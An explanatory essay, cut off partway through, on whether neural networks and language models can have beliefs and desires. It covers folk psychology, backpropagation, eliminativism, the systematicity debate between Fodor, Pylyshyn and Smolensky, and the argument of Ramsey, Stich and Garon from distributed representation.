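# Can neural networks have beliefs and desires, and do believers of different designs form a natural kind?

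## Beliefs, desires and neural networks

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true, and a desire is the attitude of wanting something to be so. People routinely use the two together to explain what others do. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what these states are, and since the 1980s part of the disagreement has concerned artificial neural networks, which are computer systems, loosely modelled on brains, that store what they have learned across many adjustable connections. Can such a system have beliefs and desires? And if people, dogs and some machines all have them, do these believers have anything in common beyond what makes them count as believers? Both disputes rely on some vocabulary from philosophy and a little arithmetic.

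### Explaining an act by a belief and a desire

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the everyday explanation of why Sydney got up and walked to the fridge: she thought there was beer in it, and she wanted one. Neither state would have been enough on its own. She might have gone to the shop if she had wanted a beer but believed the fridge was empty, and she would have stayed where she was if she had believed the beer was there but wanted only to sleep.

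Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in this way. The term is also used for a theory. According to Stich and Ravenscroft's *What is folk psychology?* (1994), some writers mean a theory that people carry in their heads and use for prediction, while others mean a theory implicit in the way people talk. The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated one of folk psychology's generalisations, which is reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. Suppose someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about. Then, other things being equal, she will try to bring Q about. For Sydney, P is having a beer and Q is going to the fridge. "Other things being equal" allows for exceptions, such as the phone ringing on the way. The generalisation does not refer to neurons, so one can sensibly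 ask whether it holds of a machine.

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. For example, one person believes that it will rain, another hopes so and a third doubts it.

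Belief-like attitudes differ from desire-like ones in what is usually called their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge and there is none, her belief is mistaken. If she wants there to be beer in the fridge and there is none, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

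Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. His belief is occurrent, or active, when he is thinking it, and standing the rest of the time. A person would also accept some things at once without ever having considered them. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets presumably believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. The brain seems unlikely to keep a separate record of each. So even for people, the picture of one stored item per belief needs some qualification before anyone applies it to a machine.

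### How a network computes and learns

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came along, and adds up the results plus its own constant, the bias. It passes the total through a fixed function to get its output.

Take a unit with two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5. Let the weights be 0.8 and −0.4, and the bias −0.1. The total is

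(0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.5

A common choice for the fixed function is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any total x into a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives an output of about 0.62. Changing the second weight from −0.4 to +0.4 raises the total for the same two inputs to 0.9 and the output to about 0.71. The unit does nothing else, and all the units in a simple network apply much the same function, so what the network does with an input depends on the pattern of connections and on the weights and biases.

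Training sets the weights through a great many small corrections. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines the error as half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over all output units and all training cases. We can then use calculus to work out how much the error would change if any one weight changed slightly. Suppose the output for the two inputs in the example should have been 1. Raising the first weight would reduce the error twice as fast as raising the second, because the first input is twice as large. One correction (with a step size of 1) moves the weights to about 0.89 and −0.36 and the bias to −0.01, which raises the output from 0.62 to 0.67.

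This is straightforward for a unit whose correct output the trainer knows. But most networks also have hidden units between the input and output units, and the task does not specify what these should do. Backpropagation corrects their weights too. A forward pass first computes every unit's output, layer by layer. A backward pass then starts from the errors at the output and works back through the layers. For each unit that a hidden unit feeds, it multiplies the sensitivity of the error to that unit's total input by the weight of the connecting link. The sum of these products is the hidden unit's share of the error, which the procedure uses to adjust the weights leading into that unit exactly as in the example above.

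Some tasks cannot be done without hidden units. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so the network could not do this by adding up the inputs' separate contributions. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned a solution that nobody had programmed in, using two hidden units. The weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden units off. The output unit came on only when both were off.

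Their other demonstration bears more directly on belief. They drew up an English and an Italian family tree, with the same shape and twelve people in each. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, and she is so-and-so". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the person related in that way. It trained on 100 of the facts and then got the remaining four right as well. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, such a network "can be said to 'know'" the facts if it can complete them. They put "know" in inverted commas, and much of the later philosophical argument is about whether such words apply literally to networks.

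Where in this network is the information about Colin's aunts? The input has one unit for each of the 24 people. This is local coding, or one computing element for each entity, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes as the most straightforward scheme. But these units feed into only six hidden units, too few to give each person his own. After training, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Colin was represented by a pattern of activity over the six, and each of them also helped represent everyone else.

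A distributed representation is a coding in which each item involves many units or weights and each unit or weight serves many items. Course slides from the University of Toronto similarly define it as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. Training tends to produce distributed representations unless someone prevents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports that NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, had one characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, rather than a separate unit for each.

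A network's activity changes with each input, while its weights stay the same between inputs. If a network has anything like an occurrent belief, the obvious candidate is a pattern of activity. If it has standing beliefs, the weights must presumably hold them. In the family-tree network, the weights that let it name Colin's aunts also help it produce many of the other facts. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used this overlap in 1990 to argue that such networks contain no beliefs.

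*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the transformer, the dominant design for language models in the 2020s, as a network whose units still compute weighted sums and whose training still adjusts weights to reduce an error. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance, so that the "it" in a sentence can pick up information from the noun it stands for. The output is a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the prediction objective that prediction is all the finished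 model does. How a system was trained is a different matter from what it now does, so the prediction objective alone cannot show whether a language model has beliefs.

### What it takes to realise a belief

Many philosophers are functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do. The usual comparison is with a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel, and can use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it stores and returns data for a computer in the right way. Similarly, a belief is whatever state has the typical causes and effects of a belief. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. That belief, together with a desire to wear something red, typically causes an intention to put the shirt on. The belief also tends to lead its owner, when speaking sincerely, to say that the shirt is red.

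A physical or computational state realises a belief if it plays this role. When Sydney saw the beer go into the fridge, her brain entered some state, probably a complicated one, that later combined with her thirst to send her there. That state realises her belief. In a robot that fetched beer, the realising state might be a sentence in a database or an arrangement of weights, and the functional definition allows either. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about how separate and tidy the realising state must be.

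There are three accounts of belief that recur in this debate.

On the representational account, believing something means having an inner representation with that content and using it in the right way. In Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", which the believer can use to reason and to choose means to ends. Other defenders of the account think the representation is more like a map.

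On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel in the ways typical of that belief. Someone who believes that the earth is flat tends to say so, plan journeys accordingly, and feel surprised by a photograph from space showing a round earth.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, one of its best-known defenders, accepted that a good enough chess machine would have beliefs if its moves were hard to predict from its program but easy to predict by assuming that it wants to protect its queen.

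The difference shows in the Stanford encyclopedia's example of Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He behaves in every way like someone who believes that a field goal is worth three points, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Dispositionalists and interpretationists are inclined to call him a believer because of this behaviour, and would not change their minds if his insides proved very strange. A representationalist can also guess that he has beliefs, but that is a guess about his insides and could turn out wrong. The choice of account has also affected which artificial systems are credited with beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that, among older writers, only those with a fairly undemanding dispositional view attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers, and that language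 models may qualify under a wider range of theories if their representational capacities turn out to be complex enough.

### Being a believer and belonging to a kind

Suppose that Rudolfo does count as a believer. What has anyone learned about him, apart from the fact that he meets the standard?

A natural kind is a category whose members share further properties for a reason, so that studying some members teaches us about the rest. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why pure samples share a melting point, a density and an electrical conductivity. If one pure sample melts at 1,064 °C, we can be confident that others will too. "Is gold" is therefore a projectable predicate, a description that supports reliable generalisation from observed cases to new ones. "Weighs less than a kilogram" is not projectable, because it applies to sparrows, teaspoons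 and letters, which have no such reason to share further properties. Examining many of these objects teaches us almost nothing about the next one except that it is light.

A sparrow really does weigh less than a kilogram, but things that weigh less than a kilogram are a poor subject for study. Similarly, even if neural networks can have beliefs, it remains open whether believers with different architectures (the way a system is built to process information, as opposed to what it does) have enough in common to be worth studying together. Any network that passes a test for belief must share with human believers the features that the test requires. Studying them together would yield a discovery only if they also shared some feature that the test didn't require.

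Some psychologists hold that people treat evidence unfairly when it threatens a belief central to their self-image, such as the belief that they are clever or good. Suppose this is true, and that a language model passes a fair test for having beliefs, one that checks only whether its answers and actions are coherent. We couldn't infer from the test result whether the model also protects its favourite beliefs from evidence. We would have to check, and the answer could differ from one model to the next. Anyone who expects findings of this kind to carry over from people to models is making the empirical bet, which is the wager that believers with different architectures will turn out to share important properties that the test did not check for.

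It is not obvious that even human believers form a natural kind. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023), in *The Puzzle of Belief*, argue that for any property one might use to define belief, there are apparent human beliefs that lack it. For instance, most philosophers think that nobody can simply decide to believe that it is Tuesday, but studies of religious life seem to describe people who choose their beliefs. They suggest that human belief may come in several varieties, each a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, and that researchers should look for these clusters before arguing over which of them deserve the word "belief". If they are right, a network's states might belong with one variety of human belief and have little in common with another.

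How risky the bet is also depends on which account of belief the test uses. A strict representational test requires much inner similarity, so fewer systems will pass it, and those that do will be alike in at least that respect. Rudolfo can pass a dispositional test without anyone examining his insides, so any similarity between how his head and ours work would be a real finding.

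## Eliminativism and the dispute over structured thought (1981–1988)

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) defended eliminative materialism, the thesis that folk psychology is a theory so mistaken that a finished neuroscience will displace it. If he is right, beliefs and desires do not exist, in people or in machines. His thesis challenges the assumption, shared by most people who ask whether a machine could have beliefs, that humans have them.

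### Folk psychology as a theory that could be false

Churchland began by comparing the generalisations of folk psychology with those of physics. Physicists say that a body has a mass of *n* kilograms, and their laws hold whatever number replaces *n*. For example, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Similarly, we say in everyday life that someone fears that *p*, and we rely on generalisations that hold whatever proposition replaces *p*, such as that someone who fears that *p* wants *p* to be false. These generalisations use relations between propositions in the way that physical laws use relations between numbers. On this view, when we attribute a belief to someone, we are proposing a hypothesis like any other to explain what they do.

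Churchland argued that introspection applies concepts a person has already learned, and is only as reliable as those concepts. This was his answer to the objection that we don't need a hypothesis in our own case, since we can simply notice what we believe. People once felt just as certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turning around them.

A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light with demons. Physicists drastically revised their ideas about light, but they identified it with electromagnetic radiation rather than concluding that it didn't exist. Nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles a demon closely enough to be identified with one. Churchland thought we would probably conclude that beliefs, like demons, don't exist.

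Churchland's evidence was folk psychology's record as a theory. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, perceptual illusions or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. Infants and animals learn without language, and the ability to form and store propositional attitudes is presumably itself learned, so not all learning can consist of storing such attitudes. Churchland also argued that the theory had stopped developing. People no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them, but they still explain human behaviour with much the same theory as Sophocles did. He added that physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no obvious place. He concluded only that we should take elimination seriously as a possibility.

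Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answered each complaint. They argued that psychologists have built detailed theories of perception and memory from concepts much like belief and judgment, so the everyday theory has at least been a productive source of ideas. They also saw no reason to expect one theory to explain both why people go to the fridge and why they sleep. Early theorists of optics, for example, ran into trouble because others demanded that they also explain facts that belonged to the physiology of the eye.

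They also doubted that folk psychology had stayed the same. People now appeal more readily to unconscious motives, and perhaps more to situations and less to fixed character. Even if folk psychology hadn't changed, that would be weak evidence against it. We judge that a rock broke a pot on much the same grounds as people did a thousand years ago, and nobody counts that against the judgment.

Their most important reply concerns the lack of a reduction of beliefs to neuroscience. Donald Davidson had proposed that every individual mental event is a brain event, although no laws link kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Sydney's thought about the beer could then be an event in her brain that causes her to get up, even if no neural description fits everyone who has such a thought. If this is even possible, the lack of a reduction doesn't show that beliefs are unreal. I find it hard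 to see how Churchland's argument could succeed without a further premise, though Davidson's proposal shows only that beliefs *could* exist alongside neuroscience.

Many functionalists would defend folk psychology by arguing that if brains, computers and Martians could all have beliefs, no theory of brains in particular could replace it. Churchland objected that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury". Suppose that one of them, faced with modern chemistry, had redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, the disposition to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. Many different substances could realise that state. No discovery about atoms would refute the claim that they did, but alchemy would still have been a bad theory.

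This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a functional definition is enough to protect a concept from science, but it doesn't show that belief is like the alchemist's mercury. Chemists abandoned the spirits because they had a better way to predict what metals would do, whereas neuroscientists still can't predict that Sydney will go to the fridge any better than her friends can.

Other critics thought that eliminative materialism refuted itself. They argued that a statement means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If there are no beliefs or intentions, the eliminativist's own statement is meaningless and so can't be true. Churchland replied that this assumes a theory of meaning that relies on beliefs, which is what he disputed. He borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century critic says that anyone who denies the existence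 of vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. The parallel answers the charge in this simple form. But biologists eventually explained life without vital spirit, while eliminativists still have to explain assertion and meaning without belief.

Churchland offered a few speculations about what might replace beliefs. In one, a brain's state at any moment is a complicated shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence the person would sincerely assert is a one-dimensional projection of it, like a shadow. The sentence carries some information about the state but omits most of it. Connectionist networks soon provided a working example of something similar, since a pattern of activity over many units is a point in a many-dimensional space.

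### Fodor's realism and the language of thought

Fodor was the best-known defender of the opposite view. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that for beliefs and desires to be real, there must be states that have both content and causal powers, and the generalisations of commonsense psychology must be largely true of them. If Sydney has a state that is about the beer, helps to get her out of her chair, and interacts with her other states roughly as commonsense psychology predicts, then she has a belief in Fodor's sense.

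None of this requires the state to resemble a sentence. Fodor, who had defended the language of thought in a 1975 book of that name, had a separate reason for positing one. Suppose Sydney thinks that the beer is in the fridge or the cellar, finds that it isn't in the cellar, and concludes that it is in the fridge. Her thoughts follow one another in a way that makes sense given what they mean. But her brain is a physical object, and it is not obvious how a state's meaning could affect what the state causes.

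Logic and computing suggest an answer. Logicians have shown that many inferences are valid because of the form of their sentences alone. For example, one may infer P from "P or Q" and "not Q", whatever P and Q mean. An engineer can build a machine that detects these forms and writes down the conclusion, and its steps will make sense even though it responds only to the shapes of the symbols. If thoughts are sentences in the brain, the brain could work in the same way.

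The sentences must have parts for this to work. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, explains that a complex mental symbol must literally contain other mental symbols, and its content must depend on theirs, as the content of "Mary loves John" depends on that of "loves". The hypothesis allows some mental symbols to be simple and whole faculties, such as smell, to do without complex ones.

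### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), turned this picture into an argument against connectionism as a theory of the mind. They compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The one they called Classical has a tape of symbols, and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape. The same rule works however long P and Q are, because the expression contains P as a part and the machine responds to the expression's form.

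The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". It gets the same answer, but the first node doesn't contain the second. The labels are only there for the reader, and swapping them wouldn't change how the machine runs. Using several units for each node wouldn't by itself make a difference, since a pattern can be spread over many units without any part of it having its own meaning.

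Their argument has the following premises.

1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have structured representations, built from reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to this structure.
3. A network either lacks such representations, in which case it can't explain systematicity, or has them, in which case it merely implements a Classical system.

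Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism is at best a theory of how neurons, or something like them, implement a Classical mind. On Fodor's view, a network that implemented a language of thought could have beliefs, but the fact that it was a network would be no more relevant to those beliefs than a computer's make is to the program it runs.

#### Is thought systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, but native speakers can say both. Likewise, we don't meet people who can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two shoppers, or four, but not from one about three.

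They chose this premise partly because it is weaker than the older claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists had rejected that claim, pointing out how badly people handle sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity can be shown using only ordinary sentences that people do understand.

The premise is hard to deny for adult humans and simple thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals, arguing that a creature able to pick out a picture of a square larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to pick out a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and that they were betting on the answer.

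Some philosophers think that systematicity needs no psychological explanation, because we wouldn't say that someone can think that John loves Mary unless she could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies by imagining "pseudothoughts", which are just like thoughts but lack these systematic connections. If the objection is right, a creature with only pseudothoughts has no thoughts, but we would still need to explain why people always have thoughts rather than pseudothoughts.

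#### Do structured symbols explain it?

If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" combine the same parts by the same rule, anyone who can form one can form the other. This explanation is simple, and in 1988 no one had worked out an alternative.

The Classical explanation of systematicity relies on more than representations having parts. A Classical program could have a grammar that allows "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. Its representations would be structured and its operations would respond to that structure, but it could never represent Mary as loving John. Kenneth Aizawa made this kind of objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003), concluding that neither side could explain systematicity without additional assumptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that connectionists must identify a mechanism that makes all networks systematic, rather than simply stipulate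 that they are. It seems fair to ask Classical theorists, likewise, to identify what makes the grammar allow both names in both positions.

Evolution might explain why thoughts are systematic in an insect with only four innate thoughts, about warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water. Lormand argues that it couldn't directly explain this in people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from one person to the next. Evolution would have to give people a general way of producing systematic thoughts, which would itself need explaining.

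#### Must a network lack structure or merely implement it?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case is strongest against networks that use one unit for each thought. As Lormand notes, they did very little to extend it to distributed representations. A connectionist could escape the dilemma by describing a network whose representations have usable structure without containing their constituents as literal parts, as Paul Smolensky tried to do.

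### Smolensky's subsymbols and tensor products

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished two levels at which we can describe a mind. The conceptual level describes it in terms of symbols that stand for things such as coffee or cups. The lower, subconceptual level describes it in terms of the activities of individual units, which he called subsymbols. Many subsymbols usually make up what a Classical theorist would represent with one symbol, and the units interact by arithmetic, without rules for manipulating symbols. Smolensky thought that conceptual-level rules could describe the result approximately, but that exact laws held only at the subconceptual level. Stephen Stich soon inferred from models of this kind that there might be no beliefs at all.

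Smolensky suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting its pattern for a cup without. The remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction with a can of coffee or a coffee tree would leave different features. So the network has a family of related representations of coffee, and no single one recurs in every context.

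Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that reasoning needs meanings to be more stable than this. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, the conclusion wouldn't follow, and similar meanings aren't enough unless someone can specify a kind of similarity that preserves the inference. This is a serious problem for a theory on which every meaning shifts with context, but less of a problem if the meaning of "coffee" shifts a little and that of "slower than" hardly shifts at all.

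Smolensky's tensor-product method, which he developed fully in 1990, is a more direct answer because it gives each constituent a fixed code. Each position in a sentence is called a role, and each thing that can occupy it is called a filler. Every role and every filler has its own list of numbers. To put a filler in a role, we multiply every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list and arrange the products in a grid. To represent the whole sentence, we add the grids.

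Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of the one loved be (0, 1). Let John be (1, 1) and Mary be (1, −1). We can leave out the verb, since it is the same throughout. With a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role, we get:

John as lover: [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

Mary as loved: [[0, 1], [0, −1]]

Sum, "John loves Mary": [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Exchanging the fillers gives [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] for "Mary loves John". The two sentences have different matrices even though they use the same fillers and roles. To find the lover in the second sentence, we multiply its matrix by the role vector (1, 0). The first row gives 1×1 + 1×0 = 1 and the second gives −1×1 + 1×0 = −1, so the result is (1, −1), which is Mary. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is John.

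A network can encode such a matrix as the activity of four units. Any network that builds its representations this way and can represent John as loving Mary can also represent Mary as loving John, so it is systematic in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin responded in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). When a Classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and that symbol can then have effects. When a network produces the matrix, it need not produce the vector for John anywhere. We can recover that vector by multiplying, but they argued that a constituent that is merely recoverable isn't present, so it has no causal role and can't explain what the network does.

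The example above makes this harder to see because its roles are so simple that the first column represents only John. Suppose instead that the roles are (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the one loved. "John loves Mary" is then [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and none of its columns or units is a separate symbol for John. We can still recover his vector, (1, 1), by multiplying the matrix by the lover's role, (1, 1), and halving the result.

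Yet a network can respond to the structure of a representation even when the constituents aren't separately present. If it reverses the sign of the second column, it gets [[2, 0], [0, −2]], the code for "Mary loves John". The same operation exchanges lover and loved for every pair of fillers, and neither filler's vector ever appears on its own. The activity of the four units causes the change, and the description in terms of roles and fillers explains why the change always makes sense.

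Whether this counts as a third option depends on what it takes to be a part. Fodor and McLaughlin required a constituent to be present whenever the whole is. Lormand disagrees with both sides and argues that Smolensky's representations, properly analysed, have syntactic structure and are therefore an unfamiliar kind of language of thought. This disagreement may matter less than it seems to for whether networks can have beliefs, because Fodor's conditions for realism require states with content and causal powers, and a whole matrix could have both.

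Fodor and McLaughlin had a second objection, which the sign-reversal example doesn't answer. People can build both systematic and unsystematic networks, so being a network doesn't explain why thought is always systematic. Smolensky's networks are systematic because he designed them to be, which leaves open whether a network could become systematic through training.

### Systematicity in trained networks

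Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to translate commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice and walk left", for example, becomes jump, jump, turn left, walk. A network trained on a random 80 per cent of the 20,910 commands got 99.8 per cent of the rest right.

They then made the test harder by training the networks on "jump" only by itself, along with full sets of commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "look twice". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice" at once. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Its success on the random test had evidently depended on training on each verb in many combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted this kind of gap.

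Lake and Baroni reported a different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from one task to the next, so that "jump" might call for walking in one task and looking in another. The network could succeed only by inferring each word's meaning from a few examples and combining those meanings. After this training, and without any added symbolic machinery, it got over 99 per cent of the "jump" commands right. But it failed completely on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any it had trained on.

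They also gave people a similar task with invented words. The participants gave the systematic answer about 81 per cent of the time, and the network, trained to imitate human responses, gave it about 82 per cent of the time. So people are not perfectly systematic with new material either, and a network that never made a mistake would be a poor model of them.

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much such results prove. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that the 2023 method works only in a very narrow setting, and that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematicity. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations when they were large enough and their training covered enough of the possible tasks. These conclusions are partly compatible,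 because the first concerns whether networks generalise as broadly as people do from limited experience, and the second whether ordinary networks can generalise to new combinations at all.

Together, the experiments undermine the claim that networks without built-in symbols must have arbitrary gaps. But they support Fodor and McLaughlin's narrower point that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since systematicity depends so much on training. Human thought, too, may be systematic because of experience as well as architecture.

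Redhardt and colleagues also found that when a network generalised successfully, they could recover the constituents of a task from its hidden activity with a simple linear calculation, much as multiplying by a role vector recovers John. This finding alone does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because the network may never use the information that a researcher can extract. To test whether it does, one has to change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly, as later researchers did when they looked for stored facts in language models.

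## The argument that distributed networks contain no beliefs (1990–2000)

A network could handle structured information as well as any symbolic machine and still have no beliefs, if nothing in it corresponds to believing one thing rather than another. In *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), Stich gave the example of taking a network that answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and retraining it to answer no. In a symbolic machine, the same change might amount to adding a "not" to one stored sentence. In the network, retraining changes weights throughout, and usually no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after. Stich limited his conclusion to scientific theories that posit mental symbols and deferred the question of everyday beliefs.

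Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if networks of a certain sort turn out to give the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs or other propositional attitudes. They thought it was too early to tell whether they would do so. They also noted that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument in reverse, and conclude that such networks do not give the best account of human memory. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument for that reason.

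The conclusion about people depends on how human memory works. The question is simpler for a machine, because its builders know it is a network. If having a belief requires a separate inner state, and the network has no such states, then it has no beliefs, whatever is true of people.

### Propositional modularity

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and desires are separate, meaningful inner states, each of which can have an effect while the others have none. Ramsey and colleagues held that common sense commits us to every part of this claim.

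Beliefs must have meaning because everyday generalisations about beliefs depend on what those beliefs are about. For example, someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. Her second belief has this effect because it is the belief that there is snow. In common-sense psychology, "believes that there is snow in the mountains" therefore counts as a projectable predicate.

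Beliefs have to be separate because people can apparently gain or lose them one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that he could not have this belief without many others, such as beliefs about cars and refrigerators. They claimed only that, once he has those, he can gain or lose the belief about the keys while the others stay the same.

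In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) pointed out that a man who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also stops believing that he has unplugged something. Strictly, then, people lose beliefs in small clusters rather than one at a time. Egan still granted that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity.

The most important requirement is that one belief or desire can be active while another is inactive. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes that she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes that he will be there. Either pair could cause her to go to the office. Common sense allows that only the second pair did so today, and that the first would have done so if she had not wanted to talk to her assistant. There is a fact about which pair caused her to go, even if it is hard to discover.

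The second example concerns inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, so he concludes the butler is lying. He might have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Common sense again assumes that there is generally a fact about which beliefs he used.

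### Which networks the argument concerns

Many psychological models of memory fit this picture. In the semantic networks of the early 1970s, every stored proposition had its own node, joined by labelled links to the concepts involved. A researcher could delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the other propositions. She could also check whether a particular search had activated that node, since not every search did.

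Despite the name, a semantic network is very different from the networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, which have three features:

1. Their weights and biases store information in a widely distributed way, so that nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition.
2. Their hidden units are subsymbolic, in Smolensky's term. No single unit, and no small group of them, has a natural reading as a symbol for something such as fur.
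3. Their designers offer them as models of thinking itself, rather than of the machinery that carries out some other kind of thinking.

The third feature concerns how we interpret a network. If a network were only the hardware for a symbolic program, beliefs could be separate items in the program, however the hardware stored them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had left this possibility open to connectionists.

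Not every trained network has the second feature. In the family-tree network of Rumelhart and his colleagues, for example, several hidden units had a fairly clear meaning. The argument therefore doesn't apply to networks in general, and someone who wants to apply it to a particular one first has to check whether its hidden units have clear meanings.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, to judge whether sentences are true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. They trained the network by backpropagation on 16 sentences, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

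| Sentence | Subject code | Predicate code | Correct answer | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | true | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | A and B |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | true | neither |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | B only |

Everything the network learned is in 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, four weights from the hidden units to the output, and five biases. When the network receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which are presumably percentages of full activity. The output unit combines these and gives a number close to 1, meaning "true".

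The network uses many of the same weights and biases to process different sentences. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, each with four weights leading out of it, which makes 32 weights. The five biases and the four weights into the output unit affect every answer, so 41 of the network's 73 weights and biases contribute to its answer for "Dogs have fur". "Cats have paws" also uses 41, and 25 of them contribute to both answers, even though the two sentences have different subjects and different predicates.

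The network had also done more than memorize its training sentences, since it correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in its training.

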